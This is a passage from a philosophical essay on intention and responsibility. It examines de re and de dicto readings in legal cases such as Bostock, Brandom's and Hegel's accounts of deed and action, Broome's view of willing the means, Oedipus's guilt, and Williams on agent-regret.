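The first reading requires a real voter whom the man pretended to be. The neighbour was dead and no longer had the right to vote, so on this reading the man was innocent. On the second, he was guilty, because he presented himself as someone with a right to vote, which he could do whether or not any such person existed. The two readings differ in the same way as wanting a particular sloop and wanting some sloop or other. As Anderson sees it, the judges overlooked the second reading. They could have convicted him without stretching the words, and a law against electoral fraud presumably exists to stop what he did.

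Anderson treats the Genocide Convention the same way. The Convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group", and judges trying crimes committed in Rwanda had to consider whether the Tutsi were such a group. If that description is part of the killers' intention, the judges can ask what kind of group the killers believed they were destroying, without settling whether the Tutsi really were an ethnic group.

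When the blog Language Log posted the abstract of Anderson's article in 2013, several readers found this example less convincing than the one about the dead voter. One complained that Anderson had in effect added a catch-all category to a list that lacked one. Another argued that once courts have interpreted a criminal law narrowly, people rely on that interpretation, so it would be unfair to convict someone because a scholar has since noticed a second reading. This is a serious objection to changing settled law, but it would have helped the man who voted as his neighbour only if an earlier court had already chosen the narrow reading.

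The legal philosopher Brian Bix responded to Anderson in the Harvard Law Review in April 2014. He argued that the old debate between textualists, who give priority to a law's words, and purposivists, who give priority to its aims, still matters for the sentences she discusses. This seems right, because linguistics can show that a sentence has two literal readings, but a judge still has to choose one and will need some view about purpose, fair warning or ordinary usage. Anderson recommends the second reading of the voting law partly because it serves the law's purpose.

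*Bostock* contains a similar ambiguity. "The county fired him because he is a man" is false if it gives the county's reason in words the county would accept, but true if it means that the county acted for a reason that in fact depended on his being a man. Alito prefers the first reading when he asks what the employer's real objection was. Gorsuch prefers the second when he writes that nothing in Title VII depends on an employer's labels. Both readings are literal, so the justices could not choose between them from the text alone.

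### After *Bostock*

The Supreme Court left open whether its reasoning applied to bathrooms, locker rooms, dress codes or other laws against sex discrimination. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), it considered a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress a person may feel when their gender identity does not match their sex. The law allows doctors to prescribe the same drugs to minors for certain other conditions. Families challenging the law argued that it discriminated by sex, because a boy could get testosterone to develop as a boy and a transgender boy could not.

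The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It did not decide whether the reasoning of *Bostock* extends beyond Title VII, because it thought the but-for test would not help the families anyway. If a transgender boy who wants testosterone for gender dysphoria had been male at birth, he still could not have it unless he had one of the permitted diagnoses. This comparison changes the patient's sex but keeps the diagnosis the same. The Court had refused when the employers in *Bostock* similarly asked it to keep sexual orientation the same. The two decisions may be consistent, since a diagnosis is not simply a relation between a patient's sex and something else, but the result again depends on which description the judges hold constant.

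In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), a transgender girl challenged a state law that kept her off her school's girls' running teams. She relied partly on Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected her Title IX claim. Kavanaugh, this time writing for the majority, called *Bostock* "not relevant" to school sports. He explained that Title VII generally requires employers to ignore a person's sex, while Title IX regulations have allowed separate teams for each sex since 1975. The majority also rejected her constitutional claim, with three justices dissenting.

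Gorsuch joined Kavanaugh's opinion and added his own account of what *Bostock* decided. Everyone in that case agreed that firing people because of their sex is unlawful discrimination, so the only question was whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is firing them because of sex. In *B. P. J.*, the question was whether a girls' team that excludes anyone born male is unlawful discrimination at all, and Title IX permits such teams.

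Justice Sotomayor accepted this distinction but pointed out that much of *Bostock* still applies. The school would have let B. P. J. run if she had been female at birth, so her sex was a but-for cause of her exclusion. She lost because Title IX allows schools to separate the sexes in sport. That exception does not extend to a chess club or a student government, and Sotomayor argued that a school that expelled students for being transgender would still break the law. The majority did not rule on such cases. The but-for test would cover them, though probably nobody in Congress in 1972 had them in mind.

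## The light switch, the burglar and the river: what a purpose requires and what it leads to

The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about whether to describe an employer's reason in his terms or their own. The American philosopher Robert Brandom has a theory of what each kind of description is for, which he developed first for reports of belief and later for action. It leads him to claim that when a man turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he knows nothing about, alerting the burglar was in a sense part of what the man intended.

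### Nicole and the cow

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom treats a belief as a commitment, roughly a claim that the believer has to stand by and defend. Anyone who reports a belief deals with both the believer's commitments and her own. Suppose she says, "Adams believes that the inventor of bifocals did not invent the lightning rod." In this de dicto report, she attributes a commitment to Adams in words he would accept. If she says instead, "Adams believes of Benjamin Franklin that he did not invent the lightning rod," she still attributes a commitment to Adams, but she also commits herself to the claim that Franklin invented bifocals, which Adams may not know. This de re report lets her check his belief against what she knows. A listener who knows that Franklin invented the lightning rod, but has never heard of bifocals, can tell that Adams is wrong from the de re report but not from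 the de dicto one.

Brandom compares these commitments to obligations. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison can't be right and doubts that Brandom's notion of commitment is about what people ought to do. This doubt matters more when Brandom turns to action, because a person might be "committed" to something in his sense without being obliged to do it or answer for it.

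Brandom's example for action is a hunter called Nicole, who shoots a cow that she takes for a deer. She fired because she wanted to shoot a deer and believed that the animal in front of her was one. This de dicto explanation gives her reasons, but it doesn't explain why she shot a cow. To explain that, we have to say that she believed, of a cow, that it was a deer.

Many philosophers have thought de re reports useless for explaining or predicting action. Suppose the cow is Nicole's own. She knows that her cow is not a deer. So she believes, of this cow, both that it is a deer and that it is not. She intends to shoot it and intends not to shoot it. If both reports are true, it is hard to see how the first can explain why she fired, or how anyone could have used it to predict that she would fire. Brandom doesn't discuss the problem.

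Crawford (2021), in *Brandom and Quine on Perspectivally Hybrid De Re Attitude Ascription*, answers that the two reports can't be joined into one, any more than the two about Ralph and Ortcutt could. He concludes that they are independent, so one can explain what she did while the other, though true, has no bearing on it. The relevant report describes the belief she formed in the situation where she acted. She came to believe that the animal was a deer by looking at it in the field, and she shot at the animal she saw there. Her belief about her own cow came from somewhere else, perhaps from years of milking it.

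Crawford makes this more precise with a distinction from Ernest Sosa and Mark Pastin. To act on a thing, a person needs a feature of it that motivates her and a feature by which she can locate it, and she has to connect the two. Ralph might tell Ortcutt, while chatting with him on the beach, that he is going to shoot the man in the brown hat on sight. Ralph has a motive for shooting Ortcutt and can locate him, but he doesn't realize that Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat.

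The argument would be circular if our only evidence that Nicole was in a different situation were that she fired. Crawford avoids this by saying that a person's situation with respect to a thing changes when she loses track of it. For example, if Ralph had followed Ortcutt from the scene of the suspected spying and watched him change his clothes, Ralph would have shot him on the beach.

This rescues de re explanations but also shows how much they depend on de dicto ones. We can choose the right report about Nicole only if we know how the animal looked to her when she fired. "She believed of a cow that it was a deer" explains the dead cow well only once we have that information.

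### The deed and the action

Brandom later found a similar pair of perspectives in the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. *Some Post-Davidsonian Elements of Hegel's Theory of Agency* (Brandom, 2011) begins with two claims of Hegel's that seem to conflict. Hegel says that "a man is what he does", so a bad painter can't console himself with the fine pictures in his head. He also says that people have a right to accept responsibility only for what they knew about and had as their purpose.

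Hegel distinguishes a person's deed from their action. The deed (*Tat*) is everything the person brings about, including whatever the accordion effect later adds. The action (*Handlung*) is the same event under its intentional descriptions only. In an example Brandom adapts from Davidson, a man in a dark house needs to see. He reasons that flipping the switch will turn on the light, which will let him see, so he flips it. "Flipping the switch" and "turning on the light" are part of his reasoning, so both describe the action. He also alerts a burglar, which is part of the deed only.

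Hegel also has two words for what the person had in mind. The purpose (*Vorsatz*) is the end as the person sees it when deciding to act. The intention (*Absicht*) covers more, including the plan for achieving the end, and it stays the same when the plan changes. Levine (2022), in *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention*, gives the example of an arsonist whose purpose is to burn down a blue house. When one shop has sold out of the fuel he wants, he goes to another, which changes his plan but not his intention to commit arson.

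So far, Brandom's account is close to common sense. But he reads Hegel as saying that an intention extends to everything the finished deed contains, whether or not the agent had it in mind. In the de re sense, then, the man who intended to turn on the light also intended to alert the burglar, though he didn't know it, because the act he intended was in fact an act of alerting a burglar.

Brandom thinks two parties have authority over what the man did. The man has authority over the intentional descriptions, because he endorsed the reasoning behind them. Other people can supply the consequential descriptions as well as he can, or better, if they saw the burglar run. The full content of the action depends on both. Since actions keep having new consequences, everyone does more than they meant to, even when everything goes to plan. Brandom calls success and failure in the everyday sense "vulgar"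 and thinks they belong late in an account of action.

### Two arguments about the burglar

Brandom's first argument for this claim uses *anaphora*, in which one expression takes its reference from another. If I point to a chair and say, "This is elegant, but it is also cheap," the word "it" gets its reference from "this". In *Agency, Intention, and the Expressive Determination of Content*, Brandom suggests that with actions, an earlier thought depends in this way on a later one. Someone thinks, "I will raise my arm in one minute," then "in thirty seconds," and finally "I raise my arm now," at which point he could just as well say, "I do this." The early thought left open how the arm would go up. The final "this" picks out one particular movement, and Brandom thinks the early thought inherits some of its content from that "this". A builder who has decided to put a doorway in the north wall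 must likewise eventually nail this board between these two, and can then say that this is what he meant to do all along.

The second argument adapts an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. At a party I say that the man in the corner drinking champagne is an economist, but the man I am looking at is drinking ginger ale. Someone who knows this can report that I said, of a man drinking ginger ale, that he is an economist. I couldn't have reported it that way, because I didn't know what was in his glass. Brandom thinks other people can report the intention of the man in the light switch example in the same way, using facts that man did not know.

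His claim about the burglar has two possible readings:

∃x (x is an alerting of the burglar and the man intends that he does x)

The man intends that ∃x (x is an alerting of the burglar and he does x)

The second is plainly false, and Brandom doesn't assert it. The first seems true at the moment the man flips the switch. By then he means to perform a particular act, and that act alerts the burglar. (Some philosophers, such as Alvin Goldman, count flipping the switch and alerting the burglar as two acts, and they would have to reject even the first reading.) But the first reading only identifies the act he intended. It would be equally true if we replaced "an alerting of the burglar" with "a disturbing of the moth on the lampshade" or "an adding of a penny to the electricity bill". A description outside the intention only has to fit the act, and need have nothing to do with why he did it.

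The party example supports no more than this. "Drinking ginger ale" helps the reporter identify the man, but it is not part of what I said about him. Brandom mentions a closer parallel in brackets, in which the switch is broken. We could then say of flipping a broken switch that the man intended to turn on the light by doing it. Like the report about Nicole, this uses the reporter's words for the thing and the agent's words for what he wanted from it, and it explains why the light stayed off.

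Brandom's own account of what it takes to form an intention also gives a reason to leave the burglar out. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he says that nobody can intend to put a ball through a hoop without knowing what would have to be true for the intention to succeed. The man knows what would have to be true for the light to be on, and none of it involves burglars.

### Crossing the river

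Levine tests the theory by comparing the burglar with a different case. A traveller intends to cross a river by the end of the day and finds that the only way across is to swim, which he had not thought of when he set out. Levine models this on an order that Brandom describes in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on Hegel. A colonel orders a captain to move his troops across a river by nightfall. The colonel does not know that the captain can do this only by cutting down sixty trees to build a bridge. Brandom says that cutting down the trees is part of the order.

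For Brandom, the swim and the burglar are alike because in each case someone has a general intention, and what he finally does makes it specific. Levine thinks this is right about the swim but wrong about the burglar. Looking back, the traveller can see that swimming was implicit in his intention, because in those circumstances he could not have carried it out any other way. He therefore has to accept the swim as his own. But alerting the burglar "in no way realizes that intention", as Levine puts it, and the man has reason to accept only that he caused it.

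Levine explains the difference by calling the alerting "completely contingent", which is not quite right. If the burglar was standing in the room with his eyes open, the man could not have lit it without alerting him, just as the traveller could not have crossed the river without swimming. The difference is that swimming got the traveller across, whereas alerting the burglar did nothing to turn on the light, which would have come on even if the burglar had been asleep. So swimming was a requirement of the traveller's purpose, while alerting the burglar was a mere consequence of what the man did. A mere consequence can be as certain as a requirement. The traveller can't swim without getting his hair wet, for example, even though wet hair doesn't help him across.

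Levine also objects that Brandom loses a distinction Hegel kept, between consequences the agent should have foreseen and those nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the arsonist's fire spreads from the blue house to the red one next door. Hegel would hold him responsible for the red house because any thinking person knows that fire spreads. Brandom would too, but on a principle that also covers the burglar. Levine limits his objection to permissible actions such as turning on a light, since we often hold wrongdoers responsible even for flukes.

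The two distinctions are independent. Burning the red house did not serve the arsonist's purpose, so it was a mere consequence, but he is clearly answerable for it. The traveller's swim was a requirement, though he might have had no way of knowing about it until he reached the bank. So a mere consequence is not part of the agent's aim, but he may still be answerable for it.

### Could everyone be responsible?

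Levine considers a reply from Brandom, who hopes for a form of social life in which people once again take responsibility for the whole deed, as the heroes of Greek tragedy did, but in which everyone shares the responsibility for what each person does. The man at the switch would then share responsibility for alerting the burglar with everyone else. Levine imagines a community that accepts responsibility for the existence of crime, and so for there being burglars to alert. He objects that this is responsibility for the conditions that made the alerting possible, not for the alerting.

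Brandom could add that a community can take responsibility for what happened on a particular night, and not just for crime in general. If the burglar knocked down a neighbour as he ran away, for example, the community might pay her hospital bill out of a common fund. But the fund would presumably also pay if the traveller got cramp in the river. If everyone is responsible for everything that anyone does, they are responsible for requirements and mere consequences alike. Sharing the responsibility changes who pays, but the difference between the two cases remains.

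Another possible reply starts from Brandom's claim that it is never too late for a larger purpose to turn an earlier failure into a useful step. Suppose the burglar drops his phone in his hurry and the man later uses it to help the police catch the whole gang. Alerting the burglar has now served one of the man's purposes, but he formed that purpose only afterwards. His later luck can't change the fact that he just wanted to see when he reached for the switch.

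The most promising reply comes from Brandom's own paper, which says that the consequences outside a person's plan "were not elements of the intention structure", although they are elements of what the person did. The traveller's plan came to include the swim, whereas the man's plan never included the burglar. So Brandom can draw Levine's distinction, but only if he stops saying that an intention extends to everything in the deed. He would be reluctant to do so, because he follows Hegel in wanting people to be able to recognise the consequences of what they do as their own. But people could surely do that without believing that they had intended those consequences, just as the man can say that he scared off a burglar, and be pleased about it, without believing that he meant to.

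### A bad poem and a mocking kindness

Levine discusses two further cases in which people find out afterwards what they intended. In the first, which is also Brandom's, a poet sets out to write a good poem and writes a bad one. He may protest that the idea was brilliant and only the execution was bad. Brandom replies that the poet never had a finished poem in his head for the execution to spoil, and that the words on the page show exactly what he intended, even if it seems otherwise to him.

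John McDowell had objected to a similar claim by Robert Pippin, another interpreter of Hegel. McDowell thought it an abuse of the word "intention" to say that the poet turns out to have intended to write that poem. In McDowell's view, the poet intentionally put those words in that order, and doing so made his intention specific rather than revealing what it had been all along. Levine thinks Brandom escapes the objection because Brandom also holds that the intention became definite only as the poet wrote.

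The poet's case seems less mysterious when compared with Nicole's. She mistook a cow for a deer, and he mistook a clumsy line for a good one. He meant to write that line, but he did not mean to write a clumsy one. The clumsiness was not a means to anything he wanted, but he can't treat it as bad luck, as he could if a printer had garbled the text.

In Levine's own, subtler version, a poet means to express melancholy about a loss, but readers find the poem bitter. They may have noticed a bitterness in him that he was unaware of. But writing a poem is a kind of experiment, and nobody can predict how the words will work together, so the poem may also have meanings that don't come from him. Levine concludes that the poem both expresses and does not express the poet's intention.

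In the other case, someone means to be kind but is subtly mocking. Imagine a woman who congratulates her brother on his first marathon by telling the whole family how marvellous it is that he finished. Levine points out that her intention was never quite what she took it to be. The mockery does not make her intention to be kind more specific, in the way that swimming made the traveller's intention to cross more specific. Her family may see this before she does, because they know how she usually talks about her brother. Levine adds that self-deception comes in degrees. The woman does partly want to be kind, so her mockery differs from that of someone who set out to mock.

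Chappell has a similar example, loosely based on *Anna Karenina*. Anna cheers so fervently for Alexei in a horse race that everybody around her, including her husband, can tell she is in love with Alexei. She realises it herself only when she notices how they react.

The usual test of a de dicto report is whether the person would accept it, but that test is less reliable in these cases. The sister would indignantly deny that she meant to mock anyone. Yet if Levine is right, "she meant to mock him" reports her own intention and not merely how others see it. Her denial is good evidence but not conclusive. Her family could also be wrong, because a clumsy compliment can hurt someone without containing any mockery, and then the hurt is a mere consequence. One remark about one marathon would not settle which it was. Doing the same thing whenever her brother succeeded at something would be stronger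 evidence that she meant to mock him.

### How finely a person may describe the means

People can abuse the distinction between requirements and mere consequences by describing their means very narrowly. The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez argued that a woman who shoots a rapist in the head to stop his attack does not choose his death, either as a means or as an end, because her purpose is to avoid being raped and this requires only that he stop. Chappell thinks that she is entirely justified but that she obviously intends to kill him. If Grisez's reasoning were sound, a bomber could say that he meant to end the war by pressing a button and not by destroying a city.

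Chappell's remedy is to appeal to the shared practice by which the man at the bar door also counted as wanting a drink. In that practice, shooting someone in the head is killing him, however the shooter describes it.

Chappell thinks two other ways of drawing the line fail. Sidgwick proposed that we intend every consequence we foresee as certain or probable. Chappell rejects this, as Audi does, and adds that people can intend what they think unlikely. For example, Chappell once tried to beat a personal best on a bike ride on a windy afternoon, while tired and unfit, without expecting to succeed.

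Other philosophers have said that we intend whatever is sufficiently "close" to what we have in mind. Chappell's counterexample is a group of people who bury a time capsule with instructions not to open it until 2350. They intend to dig a hole and to tell the people of 2350 about life in their own time. They may also be providing loot for thieves in the twenty-second century, but they do not intend that, even though it comes between the other two, at least in time.

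Shared practice gives the right answers about the light switch and the river. No competent observer would say that the man intended to alert the burglar, and anyone who saw the traveller halfway across would say that he was swimming on purpose. But shared practice is less good at explaining why these answers are right, and the idea of a requirement comes back in Chappell's discussion of a harder case. A runaway trolley is heading for five miners, and someone can divert it onto a side track where there is one miner. If the trolley then missed him, the person who had diverted it would be delighted. In a second version, the side track loops back towards the five, so they will survive only if the trolley hits the one. If it missed him this time, the person would think, "My plan has misfired." Chappell concludes that in the second case the person intends to hit the miner, and so to kill him.

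The first half of this conclusion depends on what the plan required. The second half comes from shared practice, which stops the person from saying that he needed to hit the miner but not to kill him. The two ideas seem to work better together than alone. For instance, the captain's order required timber. If the sixty trees were a village's orchard, he can't claim to have cut them down without intending to destroy the orchard, since cutting down an orchard is destroying it. The villagers' hunger the following winter is a separate matter, because it did nothing to get the troops across.

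Chappell accepts that what people do varies with their society's practices. For example, a belch after dinner is reputedly an insult to the host in Reigate and a compliment in Riyadh. What a purpose requires is less flexible. Local customs may determine what counts as destroying an orchard, but a traveller who needs a bridge to cross the river needs one whatever the customs are.

### Willing the means

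Perhaps the traveller dreads cold water and would have stayed at home if he had known he would have to swim. Levine says that a person who intends an end takes on a responsibility to will the means it necessarily requires. If this applies to means the person doesn't know about, the traveller was committed to a swim he would have refused, even before he reached the river.

The principle goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. His example is dividing a line in half by a reliable method, which requires drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. Kant adds that if I *know* the result depends on this step, in fully willing the result I also will the step. Someone who wants to halve a line but has never heard of the arcs hasn't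 willed to draw them. So Kant's principle does not apply to the swim until the traveller learns that he has no other way across.

Once he does learn it, there are two ways to state what reason asks of him:

If he intends to cross and believes that he must swim to do so, then reason requires that he intends to swim.

Reason requires that, if he intends to cross and believes that he must swim to do so, he intends to swim.

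The sentences differ only in where "reason requires" comes, but this changes their meaning. On the first, once the traveller intends to cross and believes that he must swim to do so, he must intend to swim. On the second, which the philosopher John Broome defends, reason forbids only the combination of intending to cross, believing that this takes a swim, and not intending to swim. The traveller can avoid that combination equally well by getting into the water or by giving up the crossing and going home.

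Critics such as Niko Kolodny have pointed out that the second version seems to allow too many ways to satisfy it, since the traveller could also persuade himself, against all the evidence, that a ferry will come. Broome can reply that other requirements of reason rule out believing things on no evidence, so the traveller would be satisfying one requirement by breaking another. That leaves the two options a sensible person would consider, swimming and giving up.

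Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) helps to explain why the intention still matters. Bratman argues that people with limited time have to make partial plans and work out the details later. Someone who intends to cross the river must work out how before it is time to cross. He shouldn't reconsider the whole journey at every small obstacle, though finding that he has to swim may be a good reason to think again. Bratman also warns against assuming that an intention automatically creates a reason for the means. If it did, a person could give himself a reason to do something foolish just by adopting a foolish end.

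Bratman also describes what changes when someone comes to intend a means. If the traveller decides to swim, he has to think about where to leave his boots, he can't also plan to carry a radio across, and if the current pushes him back he will try again. The man at the light switch does nothing like this to alert the burglar. If the burglar doesn't notice the light, the man doesn't keep flicking it on and off to get his attention.

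So the traveller's purpose required a swim from the start, but he had committed himself only to finding a way across or giving up the crossing. This would be true even if he turned out to love cold water. He comes to intend the swim only at the bank, if he decides to go in.

However, he can't always give up the crossing, which is the easier of the two options Broome leaves him. If he has promised to bring medicine to someone on the far side by nightfall, he is bound to that purpose and can't escape the swim simply by losing interest. He may still be excused if the current is too dangerous, but the cold is no excuse when somebody is waiting for the medicine.

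The captain's position is different because the crossing is the colonel's end, not his. The colonel might rather lose a day than destroy an orchard. The captain makes that choice for him whether he cuts down the trees or leaves the troops where they are. Brandom's remark that felling the trees is part of the order is reasonable for sixty ordinary trees in a forest, since a captain who has to get an army across a river can assume he may use some timber. It is much less convincing for an orchard that feeds a village. The colonel ordered the crossing without knowing what it would destroy, and if a messenger can reach him before nightfall, the captain should send one.

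## Oedipus: answering for a deed one did not know one was doing

The man at the light switch did not know that he was alerting a burglar, and it did him no harm. In Greek legend, Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother without knowing who they are, and he blinds himself when he finds out.

Sophocles' *Oedipus Tyrannus* (*Oedipus the King*) tells the story as a murder investigation. Oedipus grows up in Corinth believing that its king and queen, Polybus and Merope, are his parents. A drunk at a dinner says he isn't his father's son, so he goes to ask Apollo's oracle at Delphi. The oracle ignores his question and tells him that he will kill his father and have children with his mother, so he decides never to go home. At a place where three roads meet, an old man's party tries to force him off the road, and the old man hits him on the head. Oedipus kills him and, he thinks, everyone with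 him. He then rids Thebes of a monster, and the city makes him king and gives him its widowed queen, Jocasta, as his wife. Years later, he learns that the old man was Jocasta's husband, Laius, and that he himself is the son the couple had left to die on a mountain.

### What Oedipus meant to do

At the crossroads, Oedipus knew that he was striking an old man and killing him. He did not know that he was killing the king of Thebes or his own father. Similarly, he knew that he was marrying a queen, but not that she was the widow of a man he had killed, or his mother. "Oedipus intended to strike his father" therefore has a true reading and a false one:

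∃x (x is Oedipus's father and Oedipus intends that he strikes x)

Oedipus intends that ∃x (x is his father and he strikes x)

The second is false. Oedipus intended the opposite, since he had left Corinth to avoid harming his father. To carry out that intention, he had to spare the old man in the carriage, but unlike the traveller at the river, he learned this years too late to act on it.

It is harder to say whether Oedipus should have known. He had heard that Polybus might not be his father, and the oracle, without settling the matter, had told him that he would kill his father and marry his mother. A careful man might have resolved never to kill a man old enough to be his father or marry a woman old enough to be his mother. But the couple who raised him had angrily denied the rumour, and the oracle had not suggested that care could prevent what it foretold.

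### The two plays

In *Oedipus the King*, Oedipus does not plead ignorance. He finds that Jocasta has hanged herself, takes the brooches from her dress and drives them into his eyes. He begs her brother Creon to banish him, calling himself "the parricide", the killer of his father. He says Apollo brought about his troubles, but "the hand that struck my eyes was none other than my own". *I am Oedipus* reads the blinding as an act of shame, by a man who can't bear to see the people he has shamed or be seen by them. If that is right, his ignorance would have been little comfort, because he was ashamed of what he had turned out to be.

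In *Oedipus at Colonus*, which Sophocles wrote at the end of his life, Oedipus is an old beggar who has wandered to the outskirts of Athens with his daughter Antigone. He now defends himself, saying that he suffered his acts more than he did them, and that he is "pure before the law" because he acted without knowledge. He has also come to think that he punished himself too harshly. On the first day he longed for the Thebans to stone him, but the city drove him out only later, after his anger had cooled.

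Oedipus has two defences for the killing. The first is that he was hitting back at people who had attacked him. He asks whether Creon would stop to find out if a man trying to murder him was his father. If this defence works, it justifies killing the old man, and Oedipus claims that it would have held even if he had known who the man was. The second defence is ignorance, which excuses only the parricide, since he knew he was killing somebody. The first defence is weaker, because in the earlier play he describes a shove and a blow on the head, for which he tried to kill the whole party.

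When the old men of Colonus question Oedipus, he treats the marriage and the killing differently. They begin, "You have done…" and he interrupts, "I have not done it!" He says the city gave him Jocasta as a reward, and he wishes he had never accepted. But when they say that he killed his father, he answers, "I killed", and adds that he has a plea. Strictly, he did both. He married Jocasta on purpose, so he did marry his mother, just as the man who thought his cup held tea did spill the coffee.

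Even so, he feels polluted. After Theseus, the king of Athens, rescues Oedipus's daughters from Creon, Oedipus reaches out to take his hand and then draws back, because he thinks himself too stained to touch him. Many Greeks believed that killing polluted the killer, whatever he had known or intended. The Thebans accept this too. They want his grave close by, because an oracle has said that their safety depends on him, but they won't bury him in Theban soil.

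### Hegel's three rights

In *Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel says that the young Oedipus takes responsibility for too much. He writes that the heroes of Greek tragedy "accepted responsibility for the whole compass of the deed" because they had not learned to separate what happened from what they had known and meant. Modern people do separate them, so they can claim what Hegel calls the right to know, which lets them disown circumstances they were unaware of and results that were not part of their purpose. Hegel therefore concludes that Oedipus can't fairly be accused of parricide. This remark about Oedipus comes from notes taken at Hegel's lectures, which an editor later added to the text, as the translator explains in *Hegel's Philosophy Of Right*.

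Hegel's contrast between ancient and modern fits the first play better than the second, where Oedipus claims this right. *I Suffered My Deeds More Than I Acted Them*, a recent paper on Hegel and both plays, argues that the younger Oedipus was liable for his deeds but not to blame for them, and that his mistake was to take ethical responsibility for them. It explains the older Oedipus's claim to have done nothing as a shift to a different idea of what an action is.

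A right to disown whatever was not part of one's purpose could easily go too far. An arsonist who holds a match to a beam might claim that he meant to burn only the small piece of wood the flame touched. Hegel answers that a single act has a general character, which the person who does it can't remove. Someone who stabs a man injures a life, because the flesh he cuts is part of a living body.

So Hegel adds two more rights. By the *right of intention*, an act counts against someone under a general description, such as "arson" or "murder", only if he knew that it had that character. The *right of objectivity*, which belongs to the act, allows others to treat its general character as something he knew and willed, because he is a thinking being. An adult who lights a fire in a house can't excuse himself by saying it never occurred to him that houses burn. Hegel exempts children and the insane,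 wholly or almost wholly, because nobody can expect them to understand the general character of their acts.

An arsonist's fire may fail to catch, or it may spread further than he intended. In his lectures, Hegel refused to treat this as a difference between good and bad luck, and quoted the proverb "A flung stone is the devil's." Once a man has thrown a stone, he can't control whether it bounces or somebody steps into its path. But he knew this when he threw it, so he can't complain that the harm had nothing to do with him. Hegel concludes that "to act is to expose oneself to bad luck".

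The proverb's scope is not obvious. Brandom (2019), in *Heroism and Magnanimity*, quotes it to illustrate the tragic view, on which people answer for everything that follows from what they do. Levine, following Mark Alznauer, another Hegel scholar, applies it only to wrongdoers. Levine's reading seems closer to the text, since Hegel was discussing arson when he quoted the proverb.

But Levine's reading creates a difficulty about Oedipus. If wrongdoers answer even for flukes, and Oedipus did wrong in killing a group of travellers over a right of way, then he should answer for parricide as well. Hegel can avoid this conclusion because he treats circumstances separately from consequences. How far a fire spreads is a consequence of lighting it. Laius was already Oedipus's father before Oedipus raised his staff, so his fatherhood was a circumstance, like Smith's ownership of the plank that the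 man was sawing. Death belongs to the nature of a heavy blow to the head, so Oedipus must answer for the killing. He need not answer for parricide, because being somebody's father does not belong to the nature of a man in a carriage.

Hegel also allows that a person may be answerable for harm he did not do. If a tile falls from my roof and injures a passer-by, the injury is not my own doing, but Hegel says that such damage is partly chargeable to me because the thing that caused it is mine.

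### Confession and forgiveness

Brandom agrees that the modern view is fairer than the heroic one, but he thinks that people who take responsibility only for what they intended come to see much of what they do as having nothing to do with them. He therefore wants the community to share responsibility for the whole deed.

In *Confession and Forgiveness, Recollection and Trust*, Brandom takes as his model a parable from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, in which a wrongdoer confesses to a judge. The wrongdoer admits that he did not act purely from duty, since his own desires and history played a part, and he expects the judge to admit the same. The judge refuses. He explains other people's actions by their motives but presents his own verdicts as simply correct, as though his circumstances could not have influenced them. Eventually the hard-hearted judge relents, confesses that he is like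 the wrongdoer, and forgives him.

For Brandom, forgiving takes two kinds of work beyond saying "I forgive you." The first is repair, since other people can still help a deed turn out better. The second is retelling what happened to bring out a principle that the forgiver can accept too, much as a common-law judge finds in earlier decisions a rule she is willing to follow.

Theseus does something like the first kind of work at Colonus. He shelters the exiled Oedipus, offers him a home and promises him a burial, and Oedipus says that his grave will protect Athens. Thanks to Theseus, the man whose crime brought a plague on Thebes ends up defending Athens. For the second kind of work, a forgiving Theban could say that Oedipus was trying all along to protect the two people he believed to be his parents. This is true and does him credit, but it is much harder to find an acceptable principle in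 his attack on the rest of the travellers.

Brandom admits that some deeds seem unforgivable. But he says that someone who can't forgive carries at least equal responsibility for that failure, and should confess it and trust that others will do better. This seems unfair to victims. Suppose the old man's herald had a sister. She may never find a story about the crossroads that she can accept, but it is hard to see what she would have to confess. Brandom can reply that people can be committed to forgiveness as an ideal even though they often fall short of it. That makes the demand gentler, but her grief would still count as a shortcoming.

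The philosopher Slavoj Žižek has called this trust in forgiveness naive. In *Précis of A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom (2020) agrees with him about how common conflict and failure are, but replies that people can repair their commitments when they look back, although they see them breaking down when they look ahead. This answers the charge that he is too cheerful, but the herald's sister could accept all of it and still not owe anyone her forgiveness.

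A further objection is that if everybody is responsible for what each person does, nobody in particular has to answer for it. Brandom replies that the agent's role "is not obliterated". The agent is responsible for confessing and other people for forgiving and repairing, so no other Theban can confess in Oedipus's place.

This reply only partly succeeds. It leaves Oedipus with a task of his own, but since he must confess even the unintended consequences of what he did, it is unclear how much of his right to disown them remains. It also leaves open who should do the repairing, because a duty that falls on everyone does not determine who in particular should shelter the blind Oedipus. Theseus was the right person because Oedipus had come to his country as a suppliant and Theseus had the power to protect him.

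It may be better to ask what particular people contributed. Laius and Jocasta left a baby to die. Polybus and Merope raised him without telling him he was adopted, and were angry when a stranger nearly did. The Thebans gave their queen as a prize to a newcomer while their king's murder was unsolved. Each could fairly face questions about their own part without having to answer for the whole story.

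### The lorry driver

In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Both may wish the accident had never happened, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Williams calls this *agent-regret*. Friends will rightly try to persuade the driver that he was not to blame, but Williams observes that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted their comfort too readily.

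Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, calls agent-regret a peculiar sentiment because we expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach even though he is causally but not morally responsible. Adam Smith had already raised the problem in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that someone who kills by accident owes a kind of atonement despite not being guilty, and he used Oedipus and Jocasta as examples, though he called their sense of guilt "fallacious".

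Smith is right if agent-regret includes the thought "I did wrong," but it need not. The driver may think only "I killed her," which is true and gives him reasons to act that the passenger does not have. He might write to her parents, or visit them if they would like him to. If the passenger went instead, the parents would wonder why the driver had stayed away.

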